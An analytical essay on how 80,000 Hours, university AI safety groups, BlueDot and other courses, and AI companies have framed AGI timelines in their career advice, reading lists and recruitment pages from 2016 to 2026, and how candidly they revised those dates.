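In April 2016, 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* introduced a new profile of the risks from AI. The group said many experts saw a significant chance that superintelligence, meaning machines more able than people, would arrive "sometime during this century". Soares had used almost the same phrase in MIRI's appeal nine months earlier. 80,000 Hours also stressed that the risks were neglected, since total funding for research on them was well under $10 million a year.

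In a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours' podcast, co-founder Benjamin Todd recalled that the founding of OpenAI, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and AlphaGo's win over the Go champion Lee Sedol had led to a "mini call to action" to start working on AI. He didn't follow it at first. He thought he could do more by building up effective altruism, a movement of people who look for the most effective ways to help others, because its members could later switch to whichever problem proved most pressing.

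The 2016 wording doesn't seem to have implied earlier dates than the staff believed. Todd said in the interview that ten years ago they had thought timelines were "much longer". He was speaking from memory and gave no year, but a window of 84 years would cover most forecasts held at the time.

In the group's 2017 profile, Wiblin wrote that a growing number of experts believed machines far more intelligent than people would bring a third revolution, after the agricultural and industrial ones, during the 21st century. This was a firmer claim than the year before, when experts had seen only a significant chance of it. A survey of machine learning researchers published that May gives him some support. Its combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061 of machines outperforming human workers, though that is an easier milestone than machines far more intelligent than people. Wiblin's timeframe was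 still much longer than the one discussed privately in 2017, when, as MacAskill remembers it, many people in AI safety expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. MacAskill had co-founded the group, so its staff probably knew about those discussions.

In August 2022, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton and 80,000 Hours, 2022) announced the group's longest and most detailed profile so far. Hilton explained that the profile mainly represented his own views, although the website director, Arden Koehler, and the chief executive, Howie Lempel, broadly agreed with its takeaways. They did not necessarily accept every date in it.

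### The turn of March 2025

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours and its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the group would put its new effort into AGI (80,000 Hours and Bowerman, 2025). They called AGI by 2030 plausible and wrote that this was "much sooner than most of us would have predicted 5 years ago". Most of the staff in 2020 had therefore expected AGI well after 2030, though the post doesn't give a date.

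The post did not fully defend the claim. It cited the Metaculus forecast, Epoch AI's analysis of how long companies could keep scaling up AI, the views of AI company insiders, and a review of the arguments by Convergence Analysis. The review's author was about to join 80,000 Hours.

One reader, David Mathers, objected strongly to the Metaculus forecast. He argued that a system could meet the question's criteria without being able to do a job that takes days or weeks, or to learn new tasks as quickly as people do. Bowerman agreed that the question was "a mediocre proxy for AGI" and said they had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. He added that the group mostly used a definition from Google DeepMind internally, which was AI that does at least as well as half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The strategy document behind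 the announcement contained this definition, but the staff had cut it from the forum post to save space, so readers of the post saw a date without a definition. That omission matters in career advice because AI as good as an average professional could arrive years before AI that is better than the best ones.

The staff gave no probability either, so the claim can hardly fail the comparison rule. It was also compatible with most outside forecasts. *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (Todd, 2025), published the day after the announcement, reviewed these forecasts. Metaculus users gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2031. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave it 25% by the early 2030s and 50% by 2047. Superforecasters were much more doubtful in 2022, giving it only 25% by 2047, but Samotsvety, a superforecasting team that pays special attention to AI, gave it about 28% by 2030.

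The staff's comments suggest that the older website had understated their views. In the discussion under 80,000 Hours and Bowerman's post, Cody Fenwick wrote that the site didn't fully reflect the urgency they thought AI deserved. Koehler said it didn't seem consistent with the possibility of short timelines. If so, the announcement partly corrected the understatement. MIRI's appeals in 2015 and 2016 had also expressed less urgency than their writers felt.

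In an update on 4 April, Bowerman said the group would stop writing new articles on topics unrelated to AI safety, and about 80% of podcast episodes would cover AI, up from about 40% over the previous two years. The group would set a higher bar for listing other roles on its job board and automate more of the selection in global health, climate change and animal welfare. One-to-one advising would change little, because advisers already favored people interested in AI. The group kept its general career guide and old articles online, but planned to do "little to no" research into careers outside AI.

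### The case for 2030

*The case for AGI by 2030* (Todd, 2025) set out the argument behind the announcement. In the audio version, Todd said that AGI before 2030 was definitely not guaranteed but that there was "a surprisingly good argument for it".

Todd starts by noting that the computing power companies use to train AI models had been growing about fourfold a year, while better algorithms made each unit of it go about three times further each year. Together these raised "effective" computing power about 12-fold a year. In the October 2026 update of 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, he estimates that effective computing power rose about 300,000-fold between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, and GPT-4, which could beat most high schoolers at college entrance exams. Five years of 12-fold growth would produce a similar increase (12⁵ ≈ 250,000), so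 a second jump of that size would be possible around 2028, five years after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Companies were using this computing power to build larger base models, which they then trained to reason by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as math puzzles. They also let models think for longer before answering, and turned them into agents by giving them memory and tools, so that they could plan a long task, act, look at the result and try again. In *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd expected all of this to continue until 2028 and perhaps until 2032.

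Todd then extended the trends in what AI can do. In the summary of his AGI careers guide, 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*, he wrote that there was a good chance that by 2028 agents would surpass people at coding and reasoning and complete multi-week projects on a computer. Many people would call that AGI. Todd thought it mattered more that such agents might speed up AI research itself, even if they were still limited in other ways.

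The last part of the argument explains why he singled out the years around 2030. Growth this fast needs an ever larger share of the world's money, chips, electricity and researchers. In the October 2026 version of the article, 80,000 Hours gives figures for these limits:

- AI already uses about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips. Once AI has taken over the rest, growth will depend on new factories and on machines that only one company, ASML, makes. Chip production might then grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, computing power grows by about 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56), which Todd rounds to 50%.
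- AI chips may use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40%.
- OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. Companies can't repeat that many times before they run out of talented researchers.

Todd concludes, simplifying a bit, that either AGI arrives by around 2030 or progress slows significantly. His own figures make 2030 look less decisive. He estimates that two years of progress would take three to five years once computing power grows more slowly, or five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slowed. If AGI were still two years away at the old pace in 2030, it would arrive between 2033 and 2037. For someone choosing a career, a slowdown of that size is very different from a plateau lasting decades.

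Todd thinks the best argument against AGI by 2030 is that AI may become superhuman at tasks with checkable answers but stay poor at long, messy work that depends on a lot of context. For example, if coding is half of a software engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job still takes 55% as long, so the engineer's output doesn't quite double. 80,000 Hours (2025) sent its newsletter subscribers an account of this side of the debate in June 2025, telling them there was "a good chance that AGI won't be here by 2030" and that some people thought it could be decades away.

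### Advice by age and experience

In April 2025 Todd published a post headlined "Should you quit your job – and work on risks from AI?" The guide summary is more moderate than the headline. It recommends that people with some work experience, roughly those aged 25 and over, spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. Two hundred hours is about five weeks of full-time study, whereas Critch had suggested living on savings for up to two years. According to the summary, those who can't change careers can donate, explain the issue to others, or prepare to switch later.

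Todd thought some younger people could get an entry-level job or a fellowship immediately, but that most would need one to three years to build skills in areas such as policy, machine learning or information security. As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours advised people under 24 to concentrate on building skills and connections, and people over 30 to use the skills they already had. Those aged 25 to 30 could do either.

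The summary also raises the question of whether to drop everything. Todd thought that if AGI came in three to five years, unusually good opportunities to help would continue for another one to ten years, so people should plan for the whole 4 to 15 years. On that basis he called it "probably a good deal" to spend a year becoming 30% more productive. Suppose every year counts equally and *T* is the number of years available. The investment pays off when:

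1.3 × (*T* − 1) > *T*

This gives *T* > 4.3 years. The year of training is therefore slightly worse than starting work at once if four years remain, but much better if fifteen remain (18.2 years' worth of work against 15). Todd also expected the most important moments to come late, when companies first deploy very powerful systems, which makes training more attractive even if timelines are short.

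Readers could follow most of this advice without losing much if AGI came late. Todd told everyone to have a backup plan, and suggested that undecided readers try AI work for five years, since they could probably return to their old path afterward. He opened with a bolder claim, that the chance of an "AGI-driven technological explosion before 2030" was high enough to act on. Such an explosion must be less probable than AGI alone by 2030, because AGI would also have to transform technology by then. He gave no figure for it in the summary, and readers couldn't tell how small a chance he would still consider "high enough".

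### What readers objected to

Many commenters on the March announcement worried less about the date than about losing a source of advice on other problems. Several wanted the group to launch its AGI work under a separate name, and a university organizer expected to stop sending students there for general career advice. Fenwick answered that the staff had considered a separate website and might still build one, but that their main decision was how to use their existing staff and site.

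Håkon Harnes asked whether the group had considered the damage to its reputation if AI progress plateaued at an impressive but not transformative level. Koehler agreed that this was a worry and said the staff would tell people that a plan relying on early AGI was a bet that might not pay off. Koehler added that slow AI progress would probably be "worse for our impact, but better for the world". Another commenter pointed out that the group's reputation would also benefit if it proved right.

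Koehler also wrote that the group hoped to reach new audiences, including older people and those "more motivated by urgency". This is the closest the staff came to describing urgency as a recruiting tool. It gives the group a reason to prefer urgent wording, but it doesn't show that the staff exaggerated. Koehler expected that the change might shrink the audience overall, and said it was worth making in order to tell people what the staff believed.

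Some readers challenged the timelines. One cited a 2022 forecasting tournament as evidence that wildly transformative outcomes were unlikely in the short or medium term. Fenwick replied that much had happened since 2022, and that even then the median dates for an advanced AI system were 2046 among the tournament's experts and 2060 among its superforecasters. He said the Metaculus forecast had moved from about 2057 in March 2022 to 2030, and that it had over 1,500 forecasters, compared with around 30 superforecasters in the tournament. He linked to Bowerman's caveats about the Metaculus question, but having more forecasters doesn't resolve them, because the question is about model cars and two-hour conversations rather than replacing office workers.

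A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* was suspicious of the company leaders whom Todd quoted, because Dario Amodei had predicted something much like AGI in two to three years and was still predicting two to three years 20 months later. The commenter compared this to Elon Musk's yearly promises of self-driving cars. This is a fair reason to discount Amodei's dates, but it applies less to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and whose predicted date moved several years closer. In autumn 2024 he thought AGI might be as little as ten years away, and by January 2025 his estimate was three to five years.

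Readers also disagreed about how openly the group had acted. *80 000 hours pivots to AI*, written anonymously by a young author, said the change might be justified but expressed concern about the lack of transparency and outside input. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, praised the group's transparency because it let other organizations see which work they might need to take over. They may both be right, since the group explained its decision in detail but only after making it.

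### The 2026 revision and the pages that kept 2030

80,000 Hours still had "AGI by 2030" in its own copy of the announcement in December 2025. After January 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade" and wrote in the footnote that staff now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. Other forecasters had also moved to later dates. The AI Futures Project had lengthened its timelines during 2025, and the Metaculus median was 2033 in late February 2026.

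The edit is good evidence of candor, because 80,000 Hours could have kept the more urgent "by 2030", which its staff still considered plausible.

However, "within the next decade" is less clear than "by 2030" because it doesn't give a fixed date. It means 2035 to a reader who counts from the announcement's 2025 date and 2036 to one who counts from the edit, and someone who finds the page in 2029 may take it to mean 2039. 80,000 Hours also kept its remark that this was much sooner than most staff would have predicted five years ago, although the remark was originally about 2030 and now refers to a later date.

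The group did not revise all its pages together:

| Page | Wording about dates |
|---|---|
| Announcement, own website | "By 2030" in December 2025; "within the next decade" after January 2026 |
| Announcement, Effective Altruism Forum | "By 2030", still there in October 2026 |
| Summary of the AGI careers guide | Heading "Why AGI could be here by 2030", still there in July 2026 |
| Todd's main article | "The case for AGI by 2030" in 2025; "Will we have AGI by 2030?" in October 2026 |

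80,000 Hours had a good reason to leave the forum copy unchanged, because readers' comments below it respond to the original words. Leaving the guide summary unchanged is harder to excuse. Todd wrote in it that AGI would come "in the next five years" or progress would slow, and that current trends would continue for "the next four years". Someone reading this in July 2026 would naturally count from 2026 and get dates about a year later than he meant, under a heading that still said 2030. The heading was consistent with the staff's forecast, since "could" requires only a modest probability, but it left out their view that the early 2030s were more likely.

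80,000 Hours' main page for recruits, *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, says that AI more capable than people could make the next decade "among the most pivotal in history". It also says that society is not ready and "urgently" needs people with diverse skills. Its timeframe is close to that of the revised announcement, and it too will seem to refer to a later period each year, since readers will count the decade from when they read the page.

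### Todd's three scenarios and his book

In the interview, recorded on 7 May 2026, Todd described three possible futures. In the first, people at the leading AI companies are right and build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, followed by AGI "perhaps in 2030, or even 2028, 2029". In the second, they are somewhat too optimistic, and slower growth in computing power delays the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods reach their limits and progress levels off, possibly for several decades.

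He thought established professionals could focus on the early scenario, because another few years of training would add less to what they could do. He thought students should generally aim for slightly later dates, when they might have far more influence. His rough guess was that someone who had spent ten years working up to a senior government post might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. He said most people shouldn't act as if it were "three years or nothing", although he saw a case for more urgency than ten years earlier.

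Qureshi (2026), who conducted the interview, also published a promotional summary that is in places more dramatic than the conversation. Todd had said that forecasters with good track records thought there could be a 10% chance of AI automating AI research that year, and had separately cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Qureshi's introduction attributed both figures to "some leading AI researchers", though she gave the correct sources further down. She also described the first scenario as "AGI by 2029", although Todd had named 2030 first. These changes are small, but each makes the predicted date sound earlier or the claim sound better supported, and more people probably read an episode's introduction than its transcript. She added that the window for influencing the future "could be closing fast" if the predictions were right.

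Todd was promoting a new book, also called *80,000 Hours*. The title refers to the length of a typical career, and some people had joked that it should be "8,000 Hours", or about four years of full-time work. He said most of the book explains general ways to choose a career, which readers can use whatever they think about AI. His own recommendations put AI first, especially the risks of people losing control of AI systems and of a few people using AI to gain extreme power. He based this advice on weighing the three scenarios together, not on a single forecast.

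### October 2026: a shorter timeline under a softer title

Todd had given no probabilities for his scenarios in the interview, but he added some when he updated his article in October. Assuming no major pause in AI development, 80,000 Hours now gives about 40% to the fast scenario, 30% to the medium one (before 2036) and 30% to everything else, including a long plateau. Todd warned that these figures could easily shift by 25 percentage points from one day to the next. He also wrote that AGI by 2035 seemed more than 50% likely, and that anyone who put AGI before 2030 below 10% was clearly overconfident.

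His order reverses the one in the announcement's footnote, where staff put more probability on 2030 to 2035 than on the years before. Different milestones may explain part of the difference. Todd's fast scenario is about AI with transformative effects, and AI that beats experts at almost every cognitive task might follow a year or more later, after 2030. His article also defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, which is much stricter than the definition Bowerman had given in 2025. And Todd was writing after months of striking results in mathematics, while the footnote dates from early in the year. A reader of both pages in late 2026 would get different impressions of which years mattered most, and the group did not explain the difference on either page.

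Todd's evidence for the fast scenario includes AI companies' revenue, which he puts at about $100 billion a year and growing more than threefold annually. Four more years of that growth would bring it to around $10 trillion, which he thinks only something close to AGI could earn. He also extrapolates from METR's measurements, starting in September 2026, when models could complete coding and AI research tasks that take people about three hours, at an 80% success rate. If that length keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 192 hours, slightly more than a working month, in September 2028. But METR had already reported 3.1 hours in May, so either his starting point was out of date or the trend had paused over the summer.

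His record doesn't suggest that he exaggerates AI progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. By his account, AI had already reached the top of the scale by September 2026. He underestimated progress in this case, but it is only one benchmark, and AI has advanced unusually fast in mathematics.

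Outside experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, while Todd's first two scenarios add up to 70% before 2036. The experts answered in spring, before the biggest mathematical results, and the milestones aren't identical, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. Todd tells readers in his article that many experts expect AGI much later than he does.

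Readers still can't see what would make 80,000 Hours change course. In March 2025 a forum user called untanglerfish asked the group to commit publicly to returning to its broader work if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated amount or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. Another user asked when the staff would choose their warning signs, whether they would publish them, and how likely they thought the change was to be a mistake. Neither user had received a reply by early April. In their announcement, 80,000 Hours and Bowerman had said that the staff were "planning to identify" signs that the strategy was going wrong, and the version edited in 2026 still has that wording. A published test would be more useful now than in 2025, because the page has replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade" and readers can no longer use the start of 2031 as a date to ask the group to account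 for itself. One possible test, based on Todd's extrapolation, is whether AI can reliably complete month-long projects by the end of 2028.

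## Timelines in university groups, introductory courses and fellowships, 2021 to 2026

MIT students usually get involved in AI safety through a reading group. The student club MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) runs one, described in its *Get Involved*, in which about ten students and two facilitators meet weekly for eight weeks over a free dinner, with no work between meetings. Those who finish can apply for membership, which includes 24-hour access to an office. MAIA also runs weekend retreats with the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) at Harvard, and a machine learning bootcamp outside term.

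Students often go on to a research fellowship, such as MATS or the one run by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI). CBAI offers $8,000 for ten weeks, free housing and up to $10,000 of computing. Students then apply for jobs. MAIA's members and alumni have gone to OpenAI, Anthropic, METR, Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project, among others.

What students hear about AGI timelines matters more as they commit more. If AGI is fifty years away, a student still loses very little by attending eight dinners but could lose a lot by giving up a doctorate.

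### What the courses set as reading

Many student groups started with AGI Safety Fundamentals, an eight-week syllabus that Richard Ngo compiled in 2021 for a course based in Cambridge, England. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) was still referring organizers to it in October 2023.

The 2021 version covered timelines in week 1. The assigned forecast reading was a summary of Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. Ngo told students that training a neural network as large as a human brain would probably be feasible within four decades, though the estimate was highly uncertain. Four decades from 2021 is 2061, the same as the 50% date in the main survey of AI researchers available at the time.

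In the 2022 version of *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, Ngo kept the same forecast but played down its importance. He wrote that most of the course "doesn't depend on strong claims about when AGI will arise", and asked groups not to spend too much discussion on it. He suggested that they consider what evidence would move their expectations in either direction. He also noted that the forecast was fairly consistent with the 2016 survey. The curriculum listed the newer survey, from summer 2022, only as further reading, but its forecast date was just one year earlier.

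Cotra moved to considerably earlier dates in 2022, so the students were reading a forecast she no longer held. If the course misled them about her view, it made them think she expected AGI later than she did.

Ngo set no reading that argued for much later dates. The closest was an optional report on how much longer growth in computing power could drive AI progress. He did include a discussion question about the most plausible ways "we will eventually build AGIs" could turn out to be false. This is a good question, but hard for beginners who have read only one side.

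BlueDot Impact took over the course and revised it. The 2023 version of *Unit 1* replaced the summary of Cotra's report with Scott Alexander's essay "Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work". If the method doesn't work, as the title suggests it might not, its dates could be too late as easily as too early. BlueDot also made the 2016 survey optional and moved an older reading on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself, from week 3 to the first unit, so students now met the argument for sudden progress alongside the forecast.

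By 2025 courses varied more. One student group's *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025) left timelines until week 3, after two weeks on how AI systems can acquire the wrong goals. The core readings included Epoch AI's data on trends, an essay called "What will GPT-2030 look like?" and two pieces on how AI could speed up its own development. The year 2030 appeared in the essay's title only as the date of an imagined language model. Alexander's essay was further reading. The readings included nothing that argued for long timelines and no survey, though by then the surveys' estimate for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047.

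Another BlueDot course gave more weight to early dates. The core readings for its *Unit 2* included "From GPT-4 to AGI: Counting the OOMs", a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), which argues that AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, in computing power.) An essay on why transformative AI is "really, really hard to achieve" was optional. A student who did only the required reading would have seen a detailed argument for a date twenty years earlier than the survey's without seeing a reply to it.

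### The 2026 course

BlueDot Impact's current introductory course, AGI Strategy, covers the disagreement about timelines. One of its core readings is *Why do people disagree about when powerful AI will arrive?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), written for BlueDot. It gives five reasons to expect AGI within a few years and four to think it could take decades.

The article's arguments for early dates are mostly the ones Todd made for 2030, but it adds that forecasters keep moving to earlier dates. Against early dates, it repeats Todd's doubts about work that is hard to check and adds that tasks people find trivial, such as loading a dishwasher, may be the hardest for machines. Automated researchers might also run short of computing power for experiments, and scientific discovery may depend on much more than raw intelligence.

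This is a fairer introduction than the courses of 2023 or early 2025 offered. The article also reports survey dates, but it says that the researchers surveyed in 2023 "thought AGI would arrive by 2047", when they gave HLMI only a 50% chance by then. It concludes that nobody has conclusive evidence, but that there are enough arguments for near-term AGI to take the possibility extremely seriously. Even a 10% chance of AGI by 2030 would justify taking it that seriously.

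The rest of the reading is less balanced. In February 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* listed three skeptical pieces, all optional, including "The case for multi-decade AI timelines" and "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". For another lesson in the same unit, BlueDot assigned Toner's essay on how "long" timelines have become short and "The Most Important Time in History Is Now". In its podcast summary of Toner's essay, BlueDot describes rapid AI progress as having become "mainstream expert consensus". Toner gives a range of three to twenty years, which leaves considerable room for disagreement.

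BlueDot Impact had redesigned the course by September. The lesson called "Will AI progress accelerate even faster?" in April became "How could progress accelerate from here?" in the new outline, *AGI Strategy*. The new title no longer leaves open whether progress will accelerate. However, the fourth unit now has lessons called "Examining the objections" and "Your assessment of the situation".

| Course | Where timelines come | Core reading on dates | Case for later dates | Survey date for HLMI |
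|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, 2021 | Week 1 | Summary of Cotra's report: probably within four decades | None in the core reading | 2061 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, 2022 | Week 1 | The same summary | Optional report on computing power; a discussion question | 2061, then 2060 |
| BlueDot Impact, 2023 | Unit 1 | Alexander on Cotra's method | Optional report on computing power | 2060 |
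| *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* | Week 3 | Trend data; "What will GPT-2030 look like?" | None | 2047 |
| BlueDot Impact, AGI Strategy, early 2026 | Unit 2 | Hastings-Woodhouse; Toner | Summarized in the core reading; full essays optional | 2047 |

Over these five years the survey date moved 14 years earlier. The dates in students' reading moved much further, from the 2060s to around 2030, though the 2026 course presents 2030 as one side of a debate. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) still covers timelines near the start, with "Trends & Timelines" straight after the introduction to machine learning and before any session on what could go wrong. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, also begins its *AI Futurism Reading List* with timelines. It asks readers to identify the assumptions behind existing forecasting models, which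 may be better training for judging a date than reading another essay in favor of one.

### What the recruitment pages say

The public pages of four student groups (Harvard, MIT, Michigan and UCLA) and a few programs give some idea of what students see before they apply. The sample is small, since dozens of US universities have a group. It is also uneven, because the Harvard and MIT groups, which share a parent organization, have detailed websites, while the Michigan and UCLA descriptions are only about a paragraph long.

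Only Harvard's group, AISST, puts a date on AGI. Its *Our Mission* says many experts believe that AI will match humans in all domains "within the next one or two decades", which a reader in 2026 would take to mean 2036 to 2046. The 2023 survey's 50% date for HLMI falls just after that period, so the estimate is reasonable, if a little early. *Our Mission* doesn't mention that many other experts, including many on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, expect later dates.

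MAIA introduces itself as a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI". MAISI, the group at Michigan, offers to launch students into "high-impact AI safety careers", and AI Safety at UCLA speaks of steering AI "in a direction that benefits all humans". None of these descriptions gives a year for AGI, and neither does the MATS call for fellows.

AISST, the Harvard group, called reducing catastrophic risks from AI "one of the most important problems of our time" in its 2025 call for applicants. CBAI uses almost the same phrase on its donation page and adds that students "can quickly start doing valuable research". That claim answers donors who wonder whether today's undergraduates will be ready in time, but it doesn't include a timeline.

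BlueDot Impact's application page for its *AGI Strategy* course quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that AI "could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027". The quotation was still there in December 2026. The page also quotes three other leaders, but none of them gives a date, and BlueDot quotes nobody who expects AGI to take decades. BlueDot also lists Anthropic first among the employers of its alumni. It says that a shorter course, *The Future of AI Course*, will explain why "really powerful AI could arrive this decade".

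Both claims are about what is possible, so neither commits BlueDot to a probability. But the application page leaves out reasons for doubt that the course gives students, so someone who reads only the page gets a more one-sided picture than someone who does the first two weeks' reading.

None of these organizations publishes its own forecast on its recruitment pages, so readers can't tell whether the wording suggests shorter timelines than its staff or members believe.

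### A strategy for groups with two or three years

In early 2025 an organizer published *Advice for AI safety university group organizers* on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the headline "The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups". The writer had collected most of the ideas at OASIS 4.0, a three-day workshop for organizers in Berkeley that January, and stressed that the opinions were personal.

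The main recommendation was to favor graduate students and skilled researchers who could have a meaningful impact within two to three years. The writer advised groups to run selective programs for them, and to hold small gatherings of capable people instead of large events. Organizers who already do impactful research should protect their time, because the most impactful careers to come out of these groups have often been the organizers' own. Students with technical skills who couldn't contribute to technical safety research within three years should consider AI governance, where the writer thought they would have less to learn before being useful.

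The post assumes short timelines and does little to argue for them. It opens by saying that "everyone's timelines have been shortening" and later says "if timelines are indeed likely to be short". In between, it cites two forecasters on when AI will be able to do 99% of jobs that can be done fully remotely. The writer thought human safety researchers would be largely obsolete after that point, so efforts to recruit them had a deadline.

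In November 2023 Cotra's median was 13 years away, or about 2036, while Kokotajlo's was 2027. Only Kokotajlo's forecast naturally supports planning over two or three years. The organizers' post adds that Cotra had since found AI progressing almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take experts several hours, but it gives no new median for her. Both medians match those in *AI Timelines*, a discussion that also included Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, whom the post leaves out and whose median was 40 years away. Erdil later moved his median to 2045, which fits the claim that timelines were shortening but is no reason to plan for 2027.

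Kokotajlo's own probabilities, which the post lists year by year, also leave more room for later dates than his median suggests. They add up to 50% by the end of 2027 and 76% by the end of 2035, so 24% remains for later or never. Nineteen points were on 2025 and another 19 on 2026. If both years pass without the milestone, we can rescale the remaining 62 points, and the median moves to 2032:

12 + 6 + 6 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 32 points for 2027 to 2032, just over half of 62.

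If a group had passed over a first-year undergraduate in 2025 because she would need five years to become useful, it would have turned away someone who would be ready in 2030, which on these figures is probably before the deadline. The writer allowed for something like this, advising groups to plan for successors because "timelines could be longer than you think" and new capable students arrive every year.

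One reader accepted the two-year deadline but objected to the preference for graduate students. People without much experience have often produced some of the best work in AI safety, the reader argued, so undergraduates would often look more promising over that period. The writer found this encouraging because undergraduates are easier to involve. Undergraduates could be even more valuable if governments or companies slow AI development, because today's students would then have time to become senior.

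The writer also thought that as AI advanced, emotional support for students could become a group's most important function, because a strong sense of urgency combined with powerlessness is "a recipe for burnout".

### Should students drop out or skip a doctorate?

A Carnegie Mellon student described one of the MIT and Harvard retreats in *Are we cooked?* (2026). The opinions the student wrote down on the flight to Boston in late March included "The world won't end in 5 years, dont drop out and build solid foundations."

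The people at the retreat expected AI to advance faster. The student noted a lot of emphasis on superintelligence arriving in the next two to six years (2028 to 2032). The student also heard in many talks that AI might automate all of their research within two or three years. The student had always wanted to go into academia and was surprised to meet resistance to this. On the bus back to Boston, students argued about short timelines and whether an academic career would have enough impact.

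These dates are much earlier than any on the hosts' public pages. Harvard's group writes about human-level AI arriving in one or two decades, and MIT's gives no date, yet their guests talked about superintelligence within six years. Similarly, MIRI's public fundraising appeals were calm while its researchers were more worried. But the guests' dates come from one student's account of conversations with people from many organizations, and the hosts may not have agreed with their guests.

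The student names only one speaker who gave advice about doctorates, David Bau, a professor who runs an interpretability lab. Bau's advice, which had little to do with AGI dates, was that you do a PhD only once, so you should start when you have something you need to teach others. The student decided to stick with graduate school and strong foundations in computer science and mathematics, perhaps after some time in industry or at a nonprofit, and to do more outside research.

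Others have argued against ruling out a doctorate even if AGI may come soon. An organizer with PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, met people seeking career advice who assumed a PhD was no longer an option. The organizer thought they were counting only what they could do after graduating, even though doctoral students already have some income, flexible hours, some authority and a campus full of people to organize. In an earlier forum discussion about whether it was time to drop everything for AI safety, another adviser pointed out that the Future of Life Institute was paying for doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships, so it evidently didn't want people to leave university. The adviser thought students should consider the possibility that little time was left, but that recruiters shouldn't make it their default pitch.

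How risky a doctorate looks depends heavily on the forecast. A student who began a six-year program in autumn 2025 would finish in 2031. Kokotajlo's figures in the organizers' post give a 68% chance that AI will be able to do almost all remote jobs by the end of that year. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the probability of AGI by 2039 at about 20%, so their probability for 2031 must be lower.

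A doctorate in machine learning can also produce results sooner than one in some other fields. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that publishable results in biology or astrophysics may take an entire six-year PhD, whereas AI experiments are quick. A student who publishes useful safety research in the second year has contributed by 2027, even if AGI makes the degree worthless in 2030. Limited access to the most advanced models is a better reason to hesitate over a doctorate, since many researchers feel they need to be at a company to work on them. Dropping out of an undergraduate degree is riskier, because a student without a degree or research experience has little to fall back on if AGI comes late.

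### The comparison with religion

Some academics outside AI safety have been put off by how the field recruits. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment research with the kind of suspicion you have about "someone who's trying to recruit you to ...". She didn't accuse any particular program. She also said that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. The article includes no reply from MATS, the student groups or any other training program.

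The Carnegie Mellon student's account gives the comparison some support. *Are we cooked?* says such retreats are usually held somewhere fairly remote, with most costs paid. On the second day, the student talked and thought about AI from 10 a.m. until 5 a.m. the next day. For a couple of days afterwards the student felt "alone", and learned that other attendees of these workshops feel the same way. Participants who are tired and surrounded by people who already believe a forecast are in a poor position to judge it.

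But the student also argued back, and many researchers there agreed that anyone who expected disaster within a few years should be trying to convince the public. One speaker had the audience write down their own probabilities of catastrophe under different kinds of regulation, which makes people commit to a view they can later compare with the evidence. The student went home more worried about early superintelligence but still skeptical that AI would take over research, and kept much the same career plan.

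Transformer's broader complaint is that AI safety is insular. Researchers, funders and recruiters often live and work in the same few places, so a handful of ideas can dominate. This criticism can't easily be attributed to hostility from outsiders, because Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funds MAIA. Students who hear the same AGI date from a facilitator, a retreat speaker and a fellowship mentor could be in the kind of information cascade that Raemon worried about in 2018. Courses could reduce this risk by requiring students to read one of the skeptical essays alongside a survey.

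## How frontier AI companies recruit safety researchers

Many people from the student groups and fellowships later apply to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Leaders at all three companies have said publicly that AGI, or something beyond it, could arrive by about 2030. OpenAI once based a hiring campaign on such a date. In autumn 2026, some of the most prominent appeals to the companies' safety researchers were calls for them to leave.

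### OpenAI's four-year team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. The company wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive this decade. It gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling such a system, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It also urged successful machine learning researchers who had never worked on AI safety to switch to the field.

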